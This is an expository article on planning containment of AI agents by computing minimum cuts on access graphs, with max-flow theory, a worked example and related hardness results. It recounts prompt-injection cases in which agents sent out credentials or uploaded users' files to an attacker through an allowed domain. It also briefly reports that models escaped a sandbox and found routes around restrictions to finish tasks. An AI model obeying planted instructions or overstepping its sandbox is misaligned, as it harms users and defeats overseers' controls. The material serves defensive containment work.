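# Minimum cuts for limiting an AI agent's network access, and where they fail when the agent changes its routes

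## How an AI agent's network access is drawn as a graph

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. Its tools connect it directly to some machines and services, and those machines often connect to others, so an agent may be able to affect systems that nobody meant it to reach. A company that runs an agent on its own network will usually want to keep the agent away from some systems, such as a database of customer records. One way to plan this is to draw the agent's access as a graph and compute a minimum cut. Of all the sets of links whose removal leaves no path from the agent to the database, a minimum cut is one with the lowest total weight.

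Little published work applies minimum cuts to AI agents. The method for calculating these cuts comes from network flow theory, and the practice of drawing access as a graph comes from research on computer intrusions. Evidence about what agents do on a network comes mostly from security papers and company reports published in 2025 and 2026.

### Agents and their connections

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a defined set of arguments, such as one that searches the web, queries a calendar or runs a shell command. The loop starts when a message or a scheduled event arrives. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, gives the model the request, the relevant memory and a description of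 each available tool. The model then writes its next step. If the step is a tool call, the runtime executes it and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. For instance, putting next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet takes a call to a weather service and another to write the file.

An agent's sequence of tool calls isn't fixed in advance. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) points out that tool results go back into the model's input, so anything a tool returns can change which tool the model calls next. An attacker can use this for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or log file that the agent will read. The paper describes a design for agents on Kubernetes (software for running programs across many servers) and assumes that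 a successful attacker controls every later tool call and its arguments. Under that assumption, a limit on access has to hold whatever the model tries to do, so it must be enforced outside the model.

Most agents run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses the programs inside it can use. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, programs in the sandbox reach the internet only through a proxy server outside it. The proxy checks the domain of each connection and prompts the user to confirm new domains. The list of destinations such a proxy lets through is called an allowlist. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for the Codex coding agent, describes a similar arrangement. Internet access is off by default once the agent takes over, but the user can allow chosen domains, a preset list of several dozen sites from which developers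 download software packages, or everything. Another setting permits only the types of web request that fetch information, not those that submit it.

A gateway goes further than an allowlist because all of the agent's outside requests must pass through it, and it allows or refuses each one. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can contact only the gateway, the service that looks up network names, and usually one outside address, the language model's. Servers behind the gateway hold the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) and carry out the actions. Many agents are less restricted. Those that Pirch and colleagues studied run on the user's own machine and need the user's account credentials, local files and third-party plugins to be useful. Agents also get access through connectors, which are ready-made connections to services such as a mail account or a code repository, and through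 other agents they can instruct.

### Segmentation

Network engineers used segmentation to limit access long before there were AI agents. Segmentation divides a network into zones, physically or in software, and allows only listed connections between them. The standard official account is *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Traditional zones are large. A company might separate its development systems from its production systems, or put every server in its data centre into one zone. An intruder who takes over one office computer may be able to contact every server in that zone. Microsegmentation makes the zones much smaller, so that a server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its work. Its main purpose is to limit lateral movement, an intruder's progress from one compromised machine to the next.

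The same controls apply to agents. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents that use tools, recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default, sending the exceptions through a proxy, and blocking internal segments that the agent does not need. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that attackers have many ways to move laterally through a system of cooperating models, because the output of one compromised model becomes the input of others.

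CISA leaves each organisation to work out which connections to keep. On a small network, an engineer can do this by inspection. On a larger one, two connections that each look harmless can together form a route to something sensitive, and the engineer needs a map of the whole network to see it.

### Nodes, links and directions

In an access graph, the nodes are the agent, machines, services and data stores. A directed link runs from X to Y when X can send data to Y or cause an action there. If a path of these links leads from the agent to a resource, the agent can affect that resource through the intermediate steps.

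A link in the graph can represent control over a machine or account instead of a cable. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) drew such a graph for an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The nodes are machines, user accounts and security groups, and an arrow means that the first node can control the second. A machine controls an account if the account's owner has logged in there, because the machine then holds the means to act in the owner's name. An account controls the groups it belongs to, and both accounts and groups control the machines on which they have administrator rights. For example, an attacker who takes over Alice's desktop computer can act as Alice and, through her group membership, take over a test machine. Removing Alice from the group deletes one arrow and puts the test machine out of reach. Somebody therefore has to change a configuration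 for each link removed. Dunagan and colleagues chose these changes with a method related to the minimum cut, and reduced by 96% the number of machines from which an attacker could start a large-scale attack. According to *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), such graphs have since become common among practitioners, largely through a tool named BloodHound.

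Several papers have applied the idea to agents. *ATAG* (2025) adds rules for AI-agent applications to MulVAL, an established program for generating attack graphs. The graph in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) is the closest match to the access graph. An arrow from one source to another means that the first has permission to access or influence the second, and the agent is a node with its own arrows. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) also uses users, agents, tools and databases as nodes, but its arrows represent past interactions, and each tool call adds a node.

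A graph of past interactions is useful for monitoring, but a graph used to choose which links to remove in advance has to show what the agent could do, including what it has never done. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) argues for containing a system by the paths that exist. Takashita tested this on a trading application with eight planted holes. A check that traced the possible paths through the program's code found all eight, while the existing test, which searched for forbidden strings of text, found two. Eight holes planted by the author are thin evidence, but the reasoning holds more widely because no log can contain a route that nobody has used yet.

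One can find the links by checking each place where an agent interacts with the rest of the world. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five: the user, the tools, the execution of actions, other agents, and the surrounding environment. How finely to divide the nodes is a matter of judgement. Treating a gateway with thirty tools as a single node may show paths that do not exist, because a request that enters through one tool cannot always leave through another. Merging the tools this way never hides a real path, so the error is on the safe side, though it leads to some unnecessary cuts.

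Credentials can add more links to the graph than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one code repository. If the user logs in with a common type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository that the user can access. The token therefore adds a link to each of those repositories. A permitted tool can also extend the agent's access. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no direct network route to the interface that controls the servers, but it can ask the gateway for a change, which a server behind the gateway then makes. The access graph therefore includes a path from the agent to that interface.

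Links have a direction because access often runs one way. A web server may be able to query a database that cannot start anything on the web server, and a graph without arrows would show routes that no one can take. The arrow follows the influence, which can run opposite to the direction in which the connection is opened. When a server downloads and installs a software package, the server makes the request, but the package's code then runs on the server, so the arrow goes from the package's source to the server. An arrow copied from a firewall rule would point the wrong way in this case.

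### An example network

A small invented network with six nodes can show the method: an agent A, a package proxy P that supplies software packages to developers and their programs, a tool gateway G, a shared document store W, a build server C that assembles and tests software, and a customer database D, which is the resource to protect. The number on each link is its capacity, which for now measures how disruptive it would be to remove the link, counting both the work of reconfiguration and the loss to people who use it.

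| Link | Capacity | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| A→P | 4 | The agent downloads packages from the proxy and can upload its own. |
| A→G | 6 | The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway. |
| P→C | 3 | The build server installs packages from the proxy and runs their code. |
| G→C | 2 | One of the gateway's tools starts jobs on the build server. |
| G→W | 5 | Another tool writes files to the document store. |
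| W→D | 2 | The document store refreshes its spreadsheets by running queries on the database. |
| C→D | 7 | The build server logs in to the database with a stored password to run tests. |

The agent has no link to the database, but it has three routes there:

- **A→P→C→D.** The agent uploads a package, the build server installs it, and the code in the package uses the stored password.
- **A→G→C→D.** The agent has the gateway start a job on the build server, and the job queries the database.
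- **A→G→W→D.** The agent writes a spreadsheet that contains a query, and the document store runs the query at the next refresh.

No link lies on all three routes, so removing a single link never separates A from D. Removing both of the agent's own links, A→P and A→G, which have a total weight of 10, separates them but leaves the agent with no packages or tools.

### Reaching a resource and carrying data out

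Keeping the agent from reaching the database is the right goal if the worry is that the agent might change or delete records. A different goal is to keep customer data from travelling out of the database, through the agent, to somewhere outside the company. An agent may have good reason to read the data but no reason to send it anywhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to permissions, where the right to access a document need not include the authority to transmit it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend keeping two separate graphs, one showing who holds authority and the other showing where information can flow.

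For the outflow goal, the arrows must follow the data. The build server queries the database and the answer comes back, so the access graph has C→D where the data-flow graph has D→C. The flow graph also needs a node for the outside world. Any route through the agent then has two legs, one from the database to the agent and one from the agent to the outside, and a cut on either leg is enough. The cut should go on the leg the agent can work without, which is the second for an agent that summarises customer complaints and the first for one that does research on the web. If the agent can make the build server send records out directly, the data never passes through the agent, so the build server's outgoing links must also be considered for cuts.

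Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an exercise in which both legs were open. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's internal defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, either by blocking the outgoing request, which cuts the leg from the agent to the outside address, or by keeping the file out of the agent's reach, which cuts the leg from the file to the agent.

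The outgoing leg is hard to close, even with an allowlist. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had an allowlist that included Anthropic's own servers, since the product cannot work without them. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers, and the proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the list. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general limitation that control over connections can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved destination but not from sharing too much with an approved one. An approved service that passes data on to outsiders therefore has a link to the outside in the graph. If the drawing omits this link, the leg appears closed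 when it is open.

With either goal, the problem is to decide which links to remove and then check whether the cut still works when the agent looks for another route. In the example network, a cut that closes all three routes works whichever one the agent prefers. It may stop working if the agent can add a link, for instance by finding a password in a shared document. Anthropic has observed that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. It has also observed that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

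## The minimum cut and how it is computed

Trying every set of links would find the minimum cut, but the number of sets doubles with each added link. The seven links of the example network have 128 subsets, and a network of 100 links has more than 10^30. A much faster method calculates the greatest amount of water or freight that could get from the agent to the resource if each link carried no more than its capacity. This amount always equals the weight of the minimum cut, and the calculation also finds the cut. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, published this equality in 1956, and it is now called the max-flow min-cut theorem.

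In the access graph, an edge's capacity is the penalty for removing that edge. The flow is only a device for calculating the minimum cut, so the method works even if nothing flows through the graph. The same capacities could also represent amounts of data per second.

### Flows and cuts

A flow assigns each link a number, subject to two conditions. The capacity constraint requires each number to be between zero and the link's capacity, inclusive. Conservation requires the flow into each node to equal the flow out of it, except at the agent and the resource. For example, if the build server C receives 3 from the package proxy and 2 from the gateway, it must pass 5 on to the database. The value of a flow is the total that leaves the agent minus any that returns to it. A maximum flow has the greatest possible value.

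The weight of a cut is the sum of the capacities of its links. The proof starts by dividing the nodes into an agent's side, which includes A, and a resource's side, which includes D. The links that lead from the agent's side to the resource's side form a cut, because every path from A to D must use at least one of them. Links in the opposite direction do not count towards the weight, because a path that uses one must still cross forward again to reach D.

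Every cut contains a cut of this form. After the links in any cut are removed, the nodes that the agent can still reach form the agent's side. Every link out of that side must have been removed, or the agent could reach further. A minimum cut can therefore be found by comparing only the divisions of the nodes. The example network has four nodes besides A and D, and each can go on either side, so there are 16 divisions to compare instead of 128 sets of links. That number also doubles with each added node, so a large network still needs a better method than trying every division.

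### The max-flow min-cut theorem

In any network, the value of a maximum flow equals the weight of a minimum cut. The proof has two halves.

No flow can exceed any cut. To see this, take any flow and any division of the nodes. At each node on the agent's side, subtract the flow in from the flow out, and add up the differences. By conservation, every node except the agent contributes zero, so the sum is the value of the flow. A link between two nodes on the agent's side appears in the sum twice, once as flow out and once as flow in, and cancels. Only the links between the two sides are left:

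value of the flow = (flow from the agent's side to the resource's side) − (flow in the opposite direction)

The first term on the right is at most the weight of the cut, because no link carries more than its capacity. The second term is at least zero. The value of the flow is therefore at most the weight of the cut. If the two are equal, the flow is a maximum and the cut is a minimum. Anyone can check such a pair by addition, without repeating the calculation that produced it.

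The other half of the proof is that a flow and a cut with the same number always exist. Ford and Fulkerson's method constructs both:

1. Start with no flow on any link.
2. Search for an augmenting path, which is a path from A to D along which the flow can still increase. The path may follow a link forward if the link has spare capacity, and may follow a link backward if the link already carries some flow.
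3. Find the largest amount that every step of the path allows. Add it to the flow on the forward links and subtract it from the flow on the backward ones.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no augmenting path remains.

A backward step removes some of the flow that an earlier path put on a link, so that this flow can take another route. Flow is still conserved after each round because the changes balance at every node between the path's two ends.

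When the search finally fails, the nodes it reached form the agent's side of the cut, and the rest form the resource's side. D is on the resource's side because the search did not reach it. Every link from the agent's side to the resource's side must be full, or the search would have continued along it. Every link in the opposite direction must be empty, or the search would have followed it backward. In the equation above, the first term is therefore the full weight of the cut and the second is zero. The flow equals the weight of the cut, so the flow is the maximum and the cut is the minimum.

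If the capacities are whole numbers, the search eventually finds no augmenting path, because each round adds at least 1 to the flow and no flow can exceed the weight of a cut. The same is true of fractions, since multiplying them all by a common denominator gives whole numbers. With irrational capacities, the rounds can continue forever if the paths are chosen badly, but always taking an augmenting path with the fewest links prevents this.

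### The calculation on the example network

The example network needs three rounds. The path A→P→C→D can carry 3, the capacity of P→C. The path A→G→C→D can then carry 2, the capacity of G→C. The path A→G→W→D can carry another 2, the capacity of W→D, which brings the total to 7.

| Link | Capacity | Flow | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→P | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A→G | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| P→C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| G→C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
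| G→W | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| W→D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C→D | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Another search from A reaches P and G over links with spare capacity, and then W. It gets no further because P→C, G→C and W→D are full. These three links form the minimum cut, with a weight of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. They separate the agent's side (A, P, G and W) from the resource's side (C and D).

To make this cut, the company would stop the build server from installing packages from the proxy, turn off the gateway tool that starts build jobs, and stop the document store from querying the database. The agent could still download packages and write files, and the build server could still log in to the database for its tests.

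An engineer choosing links by inspection might have removed the agent's own two links, with a total weight of 10, or the two links into the database, W→D and C→D, with a total weight of 9. Both totals exceed the minimum because each cut includes a high-weight link that the minimum cut keeps. The engineer would likely miss the minimum cut because two of its links lead into the build server and the third leads out of the document store.

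A network can have several minimum cuts, and the method above finds the one closest to the agent. Collecting the nodes from which an augmenting path could still reach D gives the one closest to the database. Here those nodes are only C and D, which gives the same division as before, so the network has no other minimum cut.

### How the weights decide the answer

If all seven weights are 1, a minimum cut is one with the fewest links. Five cuts tie at a weight of 2. The table lists them along with the two lowest-weight cuts under the original weights.

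| Links removed | Number of links | Original weight |
|---|---|---|
| P→C, G→C, W→D | 3 | 7 |
| A→P, G→C, W→D | 3 | 8 |
| A→G, P→C | 2 | 9 |
| W→D, C→D | 2 | 9 |
| A→P, A→G | 2 | 10 |
| G→W, C→D | 2 | 12 |
| A→G, C→D | 2 | 13 |

None of the two-link cuts is a minimum cut under the original weights, and the heaviest of them has almost twice the minimum weight. Counting links is a reasonable method only if they all have about the same weight.

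The version with equal weights also needs a backward step if the first path is a poor choice. If the first round sends a flow of 1 along A→G→C→D, the search can then move forward from A to P to C, but C→D is full. The flow on G→C allows a backward step from C to G, and the search continues from there to W and D. The result is a flow of 1 along A→P→C→D and another along A→G→W→D. Without the backward step, the method would have stopped at a flow of 1 instead of the maximum of 2.

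Small errors in the weights can also change the minimum cut. If P→C had a weight of 5 instead of 3, the minimum cut would be A→P, G→C and W→D, with a total weight of 8. If replacing the build server's database login had a weight of 4 instead of 7, cutting at the database would have a total weight of 6 and become the minimum cut. Repeating the calculation with each doubtful weight at its lowest and highest plausible values can show whether the cut changes. A link that stays in the minimum cut throughout is a safer choice than one that appears only at a particular estimate.

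### Removing machines and protecting several resources

Sometimes the practical choice is to take a machine out of service or move it to another network, which removes all of its links at once. Node splitting turns this into an ordinary minimum cut by replacing the machine with two nodes, an entrance and an exit, joined by one new link. The machine's incoming links lead to the entrance, its outgoing links start at the exit, and the new link's capacity is the penalty for removing the machine. Dadush, Orlin and colleagues (2025), in *From Incremental Transitive Cover to Strongly Polynomial Maximum Flow*, describe the same construction for limits on the flow through a node. Splitting every node doubles the number of nodes and adds one link per original node, so the calculation does not become much larger.

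Suppose taking the build server offline costs 4. The two links into it cost 5 together, so the new minimum cut removes the build server and the link W→D, at a total cost of 4 + 2 = 6. If the company can remove only machines, the original links are given capacities too large for any minimum cut to include them. The company then has to remove at least two machines, and three pairs work: P and G, G and C, or C and W. If the agent had a direct link to the database, removing machines would not be enough.

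Protecting several resources at once requires one more node, an artificial sink. Each resource gets a link to the sink with a capacity too large to cut, and the calculation treats the sink as the resource. Suppose the company wants to keep the agent away from the document store W as well as the database D. The minimum cut is 7 for the database alone and 5 for the document store alone. The two cuts have no link in common, so their combined capacity is 12. With an artificial sink behind W and D, the minimum cut is 9, from removing A→G and P→C. Only one of these links is among the four that the separate calculations selected.

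In the same way, an artificial source can stand for several agents. These constructions work only if every agent must lose access to every resource on the list. If one agent may use a resource that another must not, finding the set of links to cut with the lowest total weight is a much harder problem, called multicut.

### Disjoint paths and layers of cuts

When every link has a capacity of 1, the method above produces a maximum flow with either 0 or 1 on each link. One can trace a path from A to D along links that carry 1, set it aside, and repeat until no flow is left. A flow with a value of 2 therefore gives two paths that share no link. By the theorem, the greatest number of paths that share no link equals the smallest number of links whose removal separates the two nodes. Karl Menger proved a version of this for nodes in 1927, almost thirty years before the work on flows. He showed that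 when no link leads directly from one end to the other, the greatest number of paths that share no intermediate node equals the smallest number of intermediate nodes whose removal separates the ends.

In the example network, the routes A→P→C→D and A→G→W→D share no links or intermediate machines, so removing one link or one intermediate machine cannot protect the database. If every two routes in a network share a link, at least one link lies on all the routes, and removing that link is enough.

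A company may want several cuts that share no link, so that a mistake in one leaves the others in place. The greatest possible number of such cuts equals the number of links on the shortest path from the agent to the resource. There can't be more, because every cut must include at least one link of that path, and cuts that share no link must each include a different one.

To find that many, sort the nodes by their distance from the agent, counted in links. One cut consists of all the links from distance 0 to distance 1, the next of all those from distance 1 to distance 2, and so on up to the resource. No link can skip a distance, since its far end is at most one step further away than its near end, so each link belongs to one of these cuts at most. In the example network, the shortest path has three links. P and G are at distance 1, C and W at distance 2, and D at distance 3, which gives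 three layers:

- A→P and A→G, with a weight of 10
- P→C, G→C and G→W, with a weight of 10
- C→D and W→D, with a weight of 9

The minimum cut takes two links from the second layer and one from the third, so it is not itself one of these layers. It can still belong to a set of three disjoint cuts, where the other two are A→P with A→G and G→W with C→D. A company that wanted two layers could remove the minimum cut and the links G→W and C→D, for a total of 19. The agent would keep its links to the package proxy and the gateway, but the gateway could no longer write to the document store or start build jobs.

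The number of layers depends only on the length of the shortest route. If the agent had a direct link to the database, every cut would have to include that link, so a second independent layer would be impossible.

### Origin in railway planning

The work on flows began with the Soviet railways. Ford and Fulkerson got the problem from T. E. Harris, who studied rail transport at RAND with a retired general, F. S. Ross, and they stated it as finding the greatest steady flow of traffic between two cities. Harris and Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force in 1955, which the Pentagon declassified in 1999 at Alexander Schrijver's request. In *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*, Schrijver (2002) points out that Harris and Ross were looking for a minimum cut, because they wanted to know where to interrupt the traffic. They described air power as "an effective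 means of interdicting an enemy's rail system". Separating an agent from a resource is therefore close to one of the theory's original purposes.

Harris and Ross used railway divisions, the administrative districts of the rail system, as nodes because a node for every junction would have made the network too detailed. They then estimated how much traffic could pass between neighbouring divisions. They considered estimating a line's capacity "largely an art" and left it to specialists. Assigning weights to the links of an access graph takes at least as much judgement.

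Most specialists then treated a rail network as a set of separate through lines. Harris and Ross objected that traffic might still move by other routes even if all those lines were out of action. A company makes the same mistake if it blocks each of an agent's known routes to a database without checking whether the remaining links form another.

Harris and Ross tackled the problem with flooding, a technique their colleague A. W. Boldyreff had developed. It pushes as much traffic as possible through the network and sends the excess back to the start wherever a bottleneck appears. Flooding does not guarantee a maximum flow, but on a network with 105 links it produced a flow of 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. Harris and Ross also identified a cut of exactly 163,000 tons, which they labelled "the bottleneck". As Schrijver notes, the equal numbers prove that the flow was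 maximum and the cut minimum. Ford and Fulkerson's augmenting-path method, which does guarantee a maximum flow, appeared in a RAND report in December 1955.

### Running times

The running time depends on how one chooses the augmenting paths. With whole-number capacities, a maximum flow of 7 needs at most seven rounds, but a maximum flow of a million might need a million rounds. Around 1970, Jack Edmonds and Richard Karp, and independently Yefim Dinitz, found that choosing the shortest augmenting path each time limits the number of rounds regardless of the capacities. For a network with n nodes and m links, Edmonds and Karp's version takes at most about nm² steps.

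The best bound that does not depend on the size of the capacities is now about nm steps, where n is the number of nodes and m the number of links. According to Dadush and colleagues, researchers had come within a small factor of this bound by the early 1980s, and substantially improving it for general networks is still an open problem. For a network of 100,000 nodes and a million links, nm is a hundred billion. A single modern processor can carry out that many simple steps in minutes, and the bound is for the worst case, so the calculation is practical for a company's access graph, at least if nobody has to repeat it every few seconds as the graph changes.

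Faster methods exist when the capacities are whole numbers of moderate size. In 2022, Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and colleagues found the first algorithm whose running time is almost linear, meaning that it grows only slightly faster than the number of links, m. The running time is m^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The algorithm uses an interior-point method, a technique from continuous optimisation that improves the whole flow in many small steps instead of pushing it along one path at a time. A 2023 version achieves the same bound without random choices.

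Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly simplified these fast methods or extended them to related problems. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) replaces a complicated part of the earlier algorithms with a known data structure for distances in a changing graph. *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM* (Li and Wice, 2026) gives an algorithm that also runs in almost linear time, without the interior-point method. *Balancing Weights, Directed Sparsification, and Augmenting Paths* (Li, 2026) returns to Ford and Fulkerson's approach and proves a running-time bound of about m√n for networks where every link has capacity 1. It is the first augmenting-path method to improve on Dinitz's algorithm for moderately sparse networks of this kind.

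These bounds describe what happens as networks grow without limit, and they can be misleading for networks of ordinary size. Kyng and colleagues state their bound as m multiplied by e^O((log m)^(20/21) · log log m). The second factor eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of m. But if the constant hidden in the O is 1, the factor is larger than m for every network a computer could store. The proven bound is then worse than nm, though the algorithm may run faster than its bound. An engineer would do better with an older method or one designed to be implemented. *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs* (Bernstein, Blikstad and colleagues, 2025) provides a full C++ program for an algorithm that takes about n² steps, which is close to the best possible when most pairs of nodes have a link.

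Nobody has yet found a nearly linear algorithm for all networks, which would take m steps multiplied only by a power of log m. *Multiplicative Weights for Mixed Block Constraints and Maximum Multicommodity Flow* (November 2026) mentions one only as a future possibility. Such algorithms do exist for planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links. Several processors can also share the work. *Strongly Polynomial Parallel Maximum Flow Revisited* (2026) uses a 2025 algorithm that needs only about √n consecutive rounds of calculation, with many operations done in parallel in each round.

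*Directed Global Minimum Cut in Almost-Linear Time* (Fleischmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first almost-linear algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that separates some node of a directed network from another, without fixing the two nodes in advance. The algorithm came from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It also gives the first almost-linear way to find the second-smallest cut between two fixed nodes, meaning the lowest-weight cut whose weight is strictly greater than the minimum. In the example network, that cut has a weight of 8, one more than the minimum, and removes A→P instead of P→C. The company might prefer it if developers rely on the build server's access to packages, because it blocks the agent's use of the proxy and leaves the build server's link in place.

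## Controls that remove several links at once, and access the agent must keep

The minimum cut of 7 in the example network assumes that the company removes links one at a time, with a separate cost for each. Real controls often remove several links at once. Suppose the build server's links from the proxy (P→C) and the gateway (G→C) both depend on one credential, and revoking it costs 3. Revoking the credential and removing W→D, which costs 2, separates the agent from the database for 5 instead of 7.

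Both links end at the build server, so an engineer can handle this case by routing them through an extra node X in the graph and adding a link X→C, with a capacity of 3, to represent the credential. The ordinary calculation then removes X→C and W→D. The same method works for links that all start at one node, but it fails when a credential opens links in unrelated parts of the network, as an administrator's password often does.

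In the general version of the problem, each link has a label naming the control that removes it, and each control has a cost. A minimum label cut is a set of controls that blocks every path from the agent to the resource at the lowest total cost. If no two links share a label, this is the ordinary minimum cut.

### Why shared controls make the calculation hard

*Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) explains that the label version is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the input's size, would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known polynomial-time method.

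The proof uses one of those problems, hitting set. Given a collection of sets, the task is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set contains at least one of them. This becomes a label cut if each set gets a separate path from the agent to the resource, with the path's links labeled with the set's elements. Choosing an element removes every link with that label, which breaks every path whose set contains it. The smallest label cut is therefore the smallest hitting set.

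For example, suppose there are three routes and three credentials, a, b and c. One route needs a and b, another needs b and c, and the third needs a and c. Revoking any one credential leaves one route open, so the company has to revoke two.

Even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. Unless P = NP, which would give all these problems polynomial-time solutions, no polynomial-time method can always stay within a certain factor of the optimum, and this factor grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the input size. In terms of the number of links m, the best guarantee reported in *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) is a factor proportional to √m. For a network of a million links, √m is 1,000.

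These are worst cases, and an ordinary minimum cut can still provide a useful lower bound. If each control's cost is divided among its links so that the shares add up to the full cost, the weight of the minimum cut can't exceed the cost of the best label cut, because removing all of a control's links adds no more than that control's cost to the weight. In the example network, P→C and G→C get 1.5 each, and the minimum cut weighs 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 5. The company can make this cut at a cost of 5, so 5 is the minimum. The bound is less exact for the three credentials. If each costs 1, every link gets 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, but the true minimum cost is 2 because a credential can't be partly revoked.

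When only a few controls affect more than one link each, a program can try every combination of those controls. For each combination, it removes the links of the chosen controls, treats the links of the others as impossible to remove, and computes an ordinary minimum cut on the remaining network. Ten of these controls require 1,024 minimum-cut calculations.

### Steps that need several conditions at once

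The same problem arises in attack graphs, which show the sequences of steps an intruder could take. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002), each node describes the state of the whole network, including which services are running and what the intruder controls. A link is a step that changes this state, and it exists only if all the step's conditions hold. For example, to plant a file that lets other machines log in to a server without a password, the intruder needs a file-transfer service they can reach, a writable directory, and an account that can run commands.

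Each state records every condition, so an ordinary path through the graph accounts for all the combinations. But the graph can be large. A network with four target machines and eight types of attack produced 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links.

A more compact graph has one node for each condition and an AND node for each step. An intruder can pass an AND node only after meeting all the conditions that lead into it. Suppose the build server ran the agent's code only if the proxy delivered the code in a package and the gateway started a job that used the package. Blocking either link would then stop the step, so the company could remove G→C and W→D for a total of 4. The ordinary access graph shows the two links as separate routes, so its minimum cut of 7 would still protect the database but would remove P→C unnecessarily. AND nodes also bring back the hitting set problem, because blocking any one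 of a step's conditions is enough to stop it and the same condition can serve many steps.

Jha and colleagues considered how to find the smallest set of attack types whose removal leaves the intruder no path to the goal. They proved that this problem is equivalent to hitting set, where each set contains the attack types used on one path. Checking a proposed defence is much easier, because a program can delete the links that the defence removes and search for a remaining path in time proportional to the size of the graph.

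To find a defence, Jha and colleagues proposed a greedy method that repeatedly blocks the attack type found in the most remaining sets. The resulting defence is at most H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest possible one, where d is the number of sets that contain the most common attack type. If d is 1,000, this factor is about 7.5. But the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, and the guarantee is then almost useless. They also chose the attack types before looking for measures to block them, which can miss an inexpensive measure that blocks a larger set of attack types. Labelling the links with the measures avoids this problem.

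*Critical Attacks Set Identification in Attack Graphs for Computer and SCADA/ICS Networks* (Al Ghazo and Kumar, 2023) gives a faster method. It merges nodes that can all reach one another, sorts the merged nodes by distance from the target, and selects the layer of links with the fewest labels. In tests on an office network and a water-treatment system, it matched the exact answers and ran more than 65 times faster than the exact algorithm.

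Two systems are not much evidence, and the method compares only layers, which are a few of the possible cuts. In the example network with the shared credential, the three layers cost 10, 8 and 9, so the method would choose the one that costs 8, although another cut costs only 5. The method is better suited to a quick first answer than to a final choice.

### Access the agent must keep

A cut can also remove access that the agent needs. The minimum cut of 7 closes both of the agent's routes to the build server, C. If the agent's job is to run builds there, C has to be on the agent's side of the cut. An engineer can ensure this by adding a link A→C to the graph with a capacity too large for any minimum cut to include. The new minimum cut removes W→D and C→D, with a total capacity of 9. The agent can still use the build server, but the server must run its tests without the customer database.

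Putting a node on the agent's side of the cut doesn't guarantee that the agent can still reach it. Suppose the gateway also had a link to the database, G→D, with a weight of 8, and the agent had to keep its access to the document store W. If the calculation only forces W onto the agent's side, the minimum cut removes A→G, P→C and W→D, with a total weight of 11. The agent then loses access to W, because its only route there started with A→G. The lowest-weight cut that preserves this route removes G→D, W→D, P→C and G→C, with a total weight of 15.

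The company can first force the node the agent must still reach onto the agent's side of the cut, then check whether a route to it survives. If one does, no cut with a smaller total capacity can keep the node reachable, because every cut that keeps it reachable must also put it on the agent's side. Otherwise, the agent could go through the node to the resource. If no route survives, the company can choose the route it wants the agent to use and give every link on it a capacity too large to cut. This also takes only one ordinary minimum-cut calculation.

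The problem becomes hard when any surviving route is acceptable, because the number of possible routes can grow exponentially. For networks whose links work in both directions, Duan and Xu (2013), in *On the Connectivity Preserving Minimum Cut Problem*, proved that the version that removes machines is NP-complete but left open whether the version that removes links is hard.

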